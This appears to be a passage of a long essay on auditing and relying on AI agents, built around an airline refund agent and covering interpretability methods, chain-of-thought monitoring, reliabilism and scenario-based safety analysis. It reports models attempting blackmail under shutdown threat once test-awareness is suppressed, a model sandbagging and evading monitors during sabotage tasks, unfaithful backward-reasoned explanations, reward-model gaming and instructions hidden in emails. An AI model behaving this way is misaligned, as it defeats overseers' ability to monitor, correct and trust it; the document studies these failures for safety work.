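| Level of access | What the auditor receives | What an auditor of the refund agent could do |
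|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to any input | Run test conversations |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Measure how close the agent came to a refund it refused |
| White-box | Weights, activations and the ability to train the model further | Search systematically for messages that trigger forbidden refunds |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Check whether the training data included staff who bent the rules |

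Their argument is partly logical, because no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a system's other answers without further assumptions. The $3/n$ limit on failure rates depends on such assumptions. Auditors choose the questions, so their ideas about what might go wrong limit what they find. They also can't examine the system's parts separately. If the airline's agent refuses a forbidden refund, an outside auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.

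Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to a model's internals could add. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model doesn't tailor its answers to a user's politics. Testing from the outside can only collect conversations in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, since a model can't act on information it doesn't have. But a capable model will probably register the user's politics just to follow the conversation, so finding that information in its activations wouldn't prove that it influenced the answer.

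*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats outside access as the necessary minimum and examines when auditors need more. Outside tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and measure what the system does. The paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise a test and behave differently.

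The later experiments partly support Casper and colleagues. In AuditBench, reading activations helped less than asking better questions. But asking those questions required a service that accepts raw text or lets the auditor write part of the answer, so an auditor limited to the airline's chat window couldn't have asked them. In the sandbagging game, the most useful technique was training the models, which Casper and colleagues count as white-box access although it doesn't involve reading the models' internals. Neither experiment tested the value of training data and documents.

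Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and financial auditors handle secrets under contract and law. The interface is the least developed of these options, because some combinations of internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

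### From activations to features

To read a model's internals, researchers have to find units that a person can interpret. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at each of its many layers. Most artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

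Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that tend to correspond to one concept. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point, they approximate it as

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the $a_i$ are zero at any moment. A separate network learns the patterns from a large number of activations, and researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds to "policy covers illness" and "trip protection" might get the label "travel insurance". The label is a person's interpretation, and it may be too broad or simply wrong.

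Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how they produce an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models at the time. Its method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, builds a replacement for the model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons, then calculates how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the next word. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and one word of the response. Where the replacement doesn't reproduce the original's activations, the graph includes an "error" that nobody can interpret.

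One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph contained this route:

1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital.
3. Together, these activated features that make it say "Austin".

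There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most persuasive because its predicted result was a specific new answer, not just a worse one.

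The researchers also studied a model trained to satisfy the scoring systems used in AI training, including their known biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for the scoring systems' biases were active in every conversation the researchers examined, even on unrelated topics. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". But the graph also showed stronger routes to "chocolate" that bypassed these features, so the biases only partly explained the answer.

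Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are these successes, and even in them the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers say that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only modest evidence of safety, because there is a good chance the method would miss a problem.

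### Finding the words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It lists the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later on. The list is quicker to read than a trace of the full route from prompt to answer, but it doesn't show that route.

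To build the lens for layer $\ell$, they make use of the fact that a small change in the activations there leads to changes in the last layer, where the model chooses its words. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

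For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it shows up in the lens in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If $v_s$ and $v_a$ are the patterns for the two words and $c_s$ and $c_a$ are their strengths in the activation $h$, the new activation is

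$$h' = h - (c_s - c_a)\,v_s + (c_s - c_a)\,v_a$$

If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" 0.2, swapping their strengths subtracts 2.8 units of the spider pattern and adds 2.8 of the ant pattern, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

To check whether the ant pattern simply represented part of the number 6, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which each exchange worked. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and used it to find the number. On 50 two-step questions like this, exchanging the middle step produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

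The words in the lens account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but they may account for more of its reasoning. In another experiment with 90 two-step questions, the researchers split the model's representation of the middle step into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping only the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers also kept the readable part from changing in response.

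However, much of what a model does bypasses these words. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as the author, but it kept writing in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that routine processing can run without the part of the model that the lens reads, and that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might do the same. An airline agent that has handled many refunds in training might approve one this way. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and the researchers consider it only an approximation.

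Researchers have also used the lens to study whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

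If the 180 runs had been independent samples of real use, the $3/n$ limit would have ruled out a blackmail rate above about 1.7%, but the rate after suppression was 7%. The comparison is limited because there were only six versions of the scenario and suppressing so many words may have changed the model in other ways. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Still, the lens revealed a reason for good behaviour that might not hold outside a test, which a count of blackmail attempts alone could not have shown.

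Most of the evidence for the lens comes from Anthropic researchers studying the company's own models. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, but it does not independently check the main results.

### Reading an agent's chain of thought

Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text, before they answer or act. This text is another source of evidence, and anyone who can read English can follow it. The airline's agent might write "booked 31 days ago, economy, no insurance, so I can't cancel" and then refuse the request. If a person or another model reads the text as the agent writes it, they can stop a bad refund before the agent calls the tool.

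Some evidence suggests that the written reasoning helps the model reach its answers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest words in the lens, Sonnet 4.5 lost much more of its ability to solve maths problems directly than to solve the same problems with the steps written out. They think the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. On tasks too long to do internally, a model may have to write down at least some of its actual reasoning.

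But a model can write reasoning that didn't produce its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a target answer for a calculation and worked backwards, making up an intermediate value that would lead to the target. The text it wrote looked like an ordinary calculation. An airline customer who insists that the rules entitle him to a refund also gives the agent a target answer. The agent might then write a tidy argument for the refund that no supervisor would question.

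The usefulness of a model's written reasoning can also change from one model to the next. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

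OpenAI has tried to measure how well monitoring works. It defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when a model misbehaves. A related measure, controllability, is how well a model can shape its reasoning text when told to. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to do this, which it took as a good sign for monitoring.

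By contrast, Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. This is a problem for anyone relying on the reasoning text, since a model that can shape its reasoning can also leave things out of it, although Forkast calls the increase an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the model's monitorability has decreased and that it is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

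*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested Astra under normal conditions and in adversarial tests, where it encouraged Astra to evade the monitors. In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in apparently ordinary text. It infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

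In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, if the monitors that raise these flags depend on the chain of thought, a less informative chain of thought could also reduce the number of flags. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so the improvement may well be real, but the drop in flags would be stronger evidence of it if Astra were easier to monitor. OpenAI says the results make it more important to develop ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

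Astra's design has caused a separate worry. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a word, allowing more computation per word. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

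The airline's refund decisions take only a few steps, so a model may be able to make them with little written reasoning. A supervisor who reads the chain of thought will catch some mistakes, but a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that a refund was correct. The evidence may become weaker when the supplier updates the model.

### One wrong refund

Suppose the airline has not yet installed the code that checks the four cancellation conditions. A customer with an uninsured economy ticket, booked a month ago, says she has to attend her father's funeral. The agent cancels the booking and refunds \$420. The log shows the database returned the right booking date and insurance status, so bad data wasn't the cause.

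The chain of thought is the easiest place to look next. It might contain the sentence "bereavement is covered by the customer's insurance", from which the supervisor would learn that the agent had misread the record. Or it might contain only "the customer qualifies for a refund". Even the more detailed sentence could be a justification for a decision the agent had already reached in some other way.

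The airline can test the explanation without looking inside the agent by rerunning the conversation on a copy of the database, with and without the mention of the funeral. If the agent grants the refund in 40 of 50 runs with the funeral and in 3 of 50 without it, then mentioning the funeral makes a large difference in this conversation. But the test wouldn't show whether the agent believed that the insurance covered funerals or had learned to make exceptions for grieving customers. The airline would need to know which to fix the problem, because a clearer insurance record might fix a misreading but would do nothing about a learned exception.

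Someone with access to the activations could apply the J-lens just before the agent called the cancellation tool. An airline that rents its model would probably have to ask the supplier to do this. If "exception" and "sympathy" ranked high and "covered" did not, a learned exception would look more likely. The supplier could then suppress the two high-ranking words and see whether the refunds stopped. But if no relevant words appeared, the airline couldn't rule out a learned exception, because the agent might have decided in the routine way that the lens doesn't capture.

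An attribution graph could go further and connect the word "funeral" to the agent's choice of tool. Judging by the 2025 study, though, the chance of a satisfying answer would be about one in four. It may be lower, because the prompts in the study's best-known examples were only a line or two long, while the agent's input includes a whole policy and a conversation. The graph would also cover only one word of the agent's output, and the mistake may have built up over several messages.

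The supplier's training records might contain thousands of conversations in which human staff waived a fee for a bereaved customer. Those conversations would suggest where such a habit came from, but not that the habit caused this refund. None of these methods would show how many other customers have received the same forbidden refund. To find out, the airline would have to count the refunded cancellations in its records that met none of the four conditions.

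## Whether an agent can be trusted without being understood

An airline could try every method of interpreting a model and still not learn why its agent gave the grieving customer a forbidden refund. It would have to decide whether to keep using an agent whose behavior nobody can explain. People often make similar decisions. Passengers fly on engines they don't understand, and patients take medicines whose effects their doctors can't fully explain.

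Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will do its job, as people do with a lock or a timetable. Many philosophers think trust involves something more, such as expecting the other party to care about one's interests. That would explain why people feel betrayed by a friend but only let down by a lock. The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and a co-author survey the dispute over whether trust in AI needs such an "extra factor". The airline doesn't have to settle that dispute, because it mainly needs good reasons to rely on its agent. It is harder to decide whether good results are enough reason to do so.

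### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for at least half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. The best evidence of this kind comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. If the treated patients do better by more than luck would explain, the treatment is very probably the cause, even if nobody can say how it works.

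Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on opaque AI systems in the same way. They contrast medicine with engineering. A structural engineer's explanation of why a bridge will hold is good evidence that it will, because the theory behind it is nearly complete. Theories of disease are far less complete, and explanations based on them often turn out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually disproved this. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who didn't. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most had a plausible theory behind them.

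Where theory is this weak, a good test result is better evidence than a good explanation. Preferring readable systems can then do harm. Suppose an opaque agent mishandles 1% of the airline's conversations and a readable one mishandles 3%. Over 10,000 conversations, choosing the readable agent would leave 200 more customers with a wrong refund or a lost seat.

On this view, regulators should treat an AI system much as they treat a drug, approving it for specific uses, comparing it with existing practice in trials under real conditions, and continuing to check the results. Supporters also argue that the pneumonia model, which rated asthmatics as low-risk, correctly predicted who would die under normal care. The mistake, they say, would have been to use it to decide who needed care. That seems right, but the team noticed the danger because another model trained on the same data had produced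 a rule they could read.

### Computational reliabilism

The comparison with medicine shows that people rely on results they can't explain, but not why this is reasonable. One answer comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, a person who adds small numbers correctly is justified in believing the answer, even without a theory of arithmetic.

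Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations, which perform far too many steps for anyone to check. They call their version computational reliabilism. If a scientist's belief results from a reliable simulation, the belief is justified, even though she can't follow the computation. They borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup more likely than a good cup that an unreliable machine produced by luck. In symbols,

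$$P(\text{next result good} \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(\text{next result good} \mid \text{unreliable process, lucky first result})$$

This is a low bar, since an agent that handles 70% of requests correctly passes it when compared with one that handles 40%. Durán and Formanek also require a reliable process to give trustworthy results "most of the time", but the airline would still have to decide what success rate is high enough.

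Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process they use is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require scientists to have reasons for thinking it is. Those reasons need support of their own, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of support ends. They name four sources of reasons to think a process is reliable, and the table shows how they apply to the airline's agent.

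| Source | For a simulation | For the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements | Compare the agent's decisions with the written policy |
| Robustness analysis | Build several different models and see whether they agree | Give the same requests to several language models |
| Past successes and failures | Use techniques that have worked before | Find out how similar agents have done elsewhere |
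| Expert knowledge | Ask specialists to judge the assumptions and results | Ask experienced refund staff to read a sample of conversations |

These sources give weaker grounds for trusting the agent than for trusting a simulation. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of populations moving between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is good evidence because their structures were so different. Agreement between several language models is weaker evidence because they may share the same mistakes. A simulation also usually uses equations that scientists have tested separately. Nobody has equations for how a refund agent should respond to a customer, so the airline must rely more on its test results.

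Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI and argue that transparency can't do what its supporters want. To make an opaque algorithm transparent, engineers typically build a second program that shows which variables and relations are responsible for the algorithm's results. But a doctor needs some reason to believe that the second program is accurate, and it may be as opaque as the first.

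This is a good objection to separate explanatory models, and Rudin makes a similar one. It applies much less to a model that is readable from the start, which needs no second program to explain it. It also doesn't undermine experiments that alter a model's internals, such as the one that swapped "spider" for "ant", because they test an explanation by its predictions, not by how convincing it looks.

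Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They present reliabilism as not needing it, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out this conflict. Durán and Jongsma's reply, *Response to our reviewers*, lists the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency first among the worries that the commentators shared. Durán draws the contrast more clearly in a later chapter, where transparency justifies a result by what people can show about the algorithm's internal workings, while reliabilism justifies it from outside the algorithm. The chapter also extends the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms.

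### From a justified belief to a justified action

Even if reliabilism is correct, it only justifies believing a result. Durán and Jongsma say that acting on the result needs further justification. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups want to keep the baby safe and may believe the algorithm, so its accuracy can't settle what they should do.

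In that account, a doctor decides whether to act on a result before treatment begins. An agent can act without that check, so the airline has to judge whether acting on such results is wise when it decides which actions the agent may take alone. A good record is one reason to allow an action, but how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it also matter.

Véliz and colleagues add that a result may already contain a value judgement. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may give more weight to a longer life than to avoiding pain, and if it is opaque, the patient has little chance of finding out. An airline agent that offers stranded passengers the cheapest new flight instead of the earliest one makes a similar judgement, but the airline could discover this by comparing the agent's offers with the available flights, without looking inside the model.

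### Where a good record stops applying

A drug trial supports later prescriptions because the drug stays the same and new patients resemble those in the trial. Neither condition holds as well for an agent. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. The airline could ask its supplier to keep the model fixed between tests, which would partly answer this objection, but its customers, fares and flights would still change.

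The main example is an algorithm that learns to associate living near a toxic factory with serious cancer. At first this improves its diagnoses. But if the factory closes and the risk disappears, the algorithm may keep recommending surgery that these patients don't need. The error is hard to notice because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Forbidden refunds are similarly hard to notice because customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed.

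Véliz and colleagues claim that only a randomised trial could reveal this kind of overtreatment, because a surgeon can't find out what would have happened to a tumour if it hadn't been removed. The airline has an easier task because it can check past refunds against the four cancellation conditions.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent's track record doesn't show where it stops applying. According to reliabilism, a process that has worked in one situation will probably work in a similar one, so somebody has to judge which situations are similar. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method that has long succeeded in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

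Suppose the airline buys a smaller carrier that sells a refundable "flex" fare. If the agent looks up each fare's rules in the database, its record on the old fares is good evidence of how it will handle the new one. If it has learned to recognise refundable tickets by the words "business class", it will wrongly refuse refunds to flex customers. Both versions of the agent would have had the same perfect record before the purchase. The airline could tell which version it has if it knew how the agent decides. It could also find out by testing the agent on flex tickets, but someone would have to think of doing this before the first flex customer asked for a refund.

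Doctors also use what they know about mechanisms to treat patients whom a drug trial excluded. If they know that the kidneys remove the drug from the body, they can reduce the dose for a patient with kidney disease. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it prevents people from making sure a model works beyond its original data, or from making good decisions with it.

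### Meeting the same aims by other means

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other aim, which they can often achieve another way. This is true of several aims the airline might have. It can check whether refunds follow the policy by comparing them with the booking records. It can also test whether the agent treats some customers worse than others by submitting the same request under different names and in different styles of English. If a customer asks why she can't have a refund, the airline can tell her that she bought an uninsured economy ticket 31 days ago. Those facts justify the refusal even if the agent reached it in some other way.

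Repairing a fault whose cause is unclear, as with the funeral refund, is harder from outside. So is predicting what the agent will do in situations nobody has tested.

The reader who objected to Muehlhauser in 2013, saying that transparency is only a means to safety, also wondered whether it had become a "lost purpose", something people pursue after forgetting what it was for. An airline could make this mistake by requiring a written reason for every refund and counting the reasons without checking any of them. The same reader suggested building systems in layers, each with its own checks. Another reader answered that engineers can do this only if they can see the system's structure and know how its parts behave. Both seem right. The airline can check refunds without understanding the language model, but it has to understand the refund tool and the database that the check depends on.

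### A clerk and an agent with the same error rate

Human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence of this and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. An airline's refunds clerk can give reasons for a decision, but she may have thought of them afterwards. Airlines employ clerks even though nobody can trace their decisions through their brains. Young (2022) reports one explanation for the double standard from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which is that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

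In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency. He argues that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person because people's brains evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so their hidden processes may lead to decisions that no human would make. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, but he thinks the argument also applies to discrimination, because an AI might invent new forms of prejudice and new ways of hiding them.

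Other philosophers reply that the explanations people accept from each other work only while nothing has broken. "She refused because she thought the ticket was a month old" is a good explanation of a clerk's decision. Suppose the agent refuses a customer because a tool sends it dates with the day and month reversed. The agent would indeed have treated the ticket as a month old, but an engineer would have to examine the tool to fix the fault.

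Suppose an airline has 50 clerks who each handle 200 conversations and make mistakes at random in 1% of them. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations also gets 1% wrong, but all its mistakes concern one insurance clause, which it always misreads. The clerks and the agent each make about 100 mistakes. If a newspaper then mentions the clause and the share of customers who ask about it rises from 1% to 20%, the clerks still make about 100 mistakes, while the agent makes 2,000. However, once the airline finds the agent's mistake, a single correction may fix every future case, which isn't possible with the clerks' scattered mistakes.

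Clerks and agents also differ in accountability, although the airline is likely to be liable for either, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. A clerk knows that her supervisor may ask about a decision, and people who give reasons often try to act consistently with them afterwards. An agent's stated reason may influence the rest of a conversation, because the model reads its own earlier text, but it normally doesn't affect conversations with later customers. An agent does have one advantage, which is that the airline can rerun a conversation 50 times with one fact changed. It can't do that with a clerk, because she would remember the first attempt.

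The clearest difference between clerks and agents is that airlines know how clerks tend to fail. Supervisors have long experience of clerks who get tired, feel sorry for a customer or do favours for friends, and airlines have built their controls around such behaviour. An agent may fail in ways they wouldn't expect from a clerk, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a hotel's email. Equal error rates therefore don't justify equal supervision, at least until the airline knows the agent's failures as well as it knows the clerks'. This supports part of Hill's argument, but it also suggests a remedy other than transparency, because an airline can learn from experience how an agent fails if the agent doesn't change too often.

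### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Seeing an agent's reasoning clearly should help the people supervising it notice its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this assumption in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Both versions made the same predictions, and only some participants could see how the model combined the facts.

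Participants who saw the workings of a model that used two facts were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice any more closely. Those who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also provided sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. A refunds supervisor may therefore find a link to the booking record more useful than a well-written paragraph about why the customer deserves a refund.

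Neither experiment shows that transparency is useless, because the participants were judging individual answers, whereas the pneumonia researchers were experts looking for faults in a whole model before anyone used it. But the results are evidence against the idea that the airline can make its agent safe by showing busy staff more of its reasoning. Véliz and colleagues suggest that transparency might offer some protection against automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a system is, but they leave this as an open empirical question. The experiments give some reason to doubt it.

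### When understanding is needed

Most people who rely on a complicated technology depend on others to understand it. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust, but that current methods of explaining neural networks do little to help most observers. He thinks it is more useful to make the surrounding system of people and institutions trustworthy. An airline passenger relies on mechanics, regulators and accident investigators instead of inspecting the engine. Similarly, a customer can reasonably rely on the refund agent if the airline tests it, corrects its mistakes and pays for the harm they cause.

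This still requires evidence, but the institution is now the one that needs it. The airline must know what its supplier tested and when the model changed, and a regulator may need to see the airline's records. None of this requires anyone to read the model's activations. But several institutions can make the same mistake, particularly if they depend on the same test results.

Transparency is therefore not always necessary for justified reliance. Aspirin is a counterexample, and so is an agent that has looked up departure times correctly for months. Transparency helps in many cases, but the apartment experiment shows that it can also be a hindrance. The original argument still holds when an agent will face situations that its record doesn't cover and nothing else would stop a serious mistake in time. People then need some understanding of how the agent decides.

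Ordinary refunds don't meet this condition if fixed code checks the policy and limits the payment. Rebooking hundreds of passengers during the airline's first major storm with the agent probably does, because the agent's record includes no such day and the last seats may be gone before anyone notices a mistake. If nobody can explain how the agent would choose between those passengers, the airline should leave the choice to its staff or have them approve each new booking. To decide this in time, the airline has to realise before the storm that its tests never included one.

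## How to list the situations an agent may meet

An airline that has never tested its agent in a storm can quickly do so once somebody thinks of it. Identifying the situations that nobody has listed yet is harder. Car and aircraft engineers have developed systematic ways to do this, and statisticians can estimate how much a list leaves out.

### Scenarios and operating domains

A scenario describes a course of events in which the agent must act, including the state of its tools, users and surroundings. For example, a snowstorm closes Denver airport at noon, 300 passengers write in within an hour, and the flight database runs 20 minutes behind. A scenario doesn't need to include how likely these events are, as a forecast would. A test case is more exact and specifies one passenger, one booking, one opening message and the result that counts as a pass, so the Denver scenario could supply hundreds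 of test cases. A threat model describes an opponent's goals and abilities, and the Denver scenario has no opponent.

An agent's operating domain is the stated set of conditions in which its developer intends it to work. A carmaker might limit an automated driving system to motorways in dry weather. The airline might limit its agent to tickets bought directly from the airline, conversations in English or Spanish, and days on which the airline has cancelled fewer than 5% of its flights. The 5% limit is useful because ordinary software can check it. If the airline wrote "normal operations" instead, someone would have to decide each day whether operations were normal. If the agent made that decision, it might get it wrong on the day of the storm.

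Tuan and Sanyal define a similar boundary, the operational envelope. It covers the subjects an agent may reason about, the actions it may take, the rules it must always obey, the regulations that apply, and how independently it may act. Their four levels of autonomy range from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards.

Even a careful boundary can include conditions nobody noticed. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a badly configured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. These customers were well inside any sensible operating domain, but someone listing the conditions that mattered would probably have thought of nationality and account type before accents.

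### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken. For example, a car's sensors may work as designed but fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts scenarios into four classes by whether the developers know of them and whether the system behaves safely in them. The table applies these classes to the airline's agent.

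| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An insured passenger falls ill, and the agent cancels and refunds her ticket correctly | A customer upgrades to business class, cancels, and recovers a fare the airline would otherwise have kept |
| **Unknown** | A customer writes half in English and half in Spanish, which nobody tested, and the agent copes | A flight stays "delayed" for two days, and nobody has considered what the agent would tell the passengers |

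The aim is to shrink both unsafe classes. Engineers shrink the known class by changing the design or narrowing the operating domain, and the unknown class by searching for dangerous scenarios. Each scenario they find counts as known and unsafe until somebody deals with it, so an airline whose list of dangerous scenarios grows from 20 to 60 in a month may be making progress. The standard requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not to prove that no unknown dangers remain, which would be impossible.

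The classes also depend on the agent's version, so after an update the airline can keep its list of scenarios but needs to reassess which ones are safe.

Developers may also design an agent to pass a fixed list of situations without making it safer in general. Under a United Nations regulation, an automatic lane-keeping system must pass a standard set of scenarios to be approved. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes that experts regularly update, randomise and modify such scenarios, partly to stop developers from designing systems around specific cases. It also recommends that operators report crashes and near misses to an independent body when a system has detected its surroundings incorrectly, as civil aviation does. The airline can easily find near misses among the requests that its refund tool rejects. Each rejected request is a possible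 mistake by the agent that caused no loss, and some will come from situations missing from the list.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

People who brainstorm tend to list situations they have already seen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson's handbook, instead starts from the harm and works backwards. In one of the handbook's examples, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. They went on pressing because the simulator's software didn't reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, which inspecting the pedals would not have revealed.

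The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable. For refunds, the airline might name two:

- L-1: The airline loses money that it didn't owe.
- L-2: A passenger loses money or a seat to which she was entitled.

The analysts next list hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. H-1 might be that the airline has paid out more than it owes on a booking, which leads to L-1. H-2 might be that a passenger has neither a usable seat nor the money the airline owes her, which leads to L-2. "The model misreads the policy" is one of many possible causes, not a hazard, and starting with it would lead the analysts to overlook the others. Leveson's handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the airline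 must not pay out more than it owes on any booking". They can add another constraint on what must happen if the first one fails.

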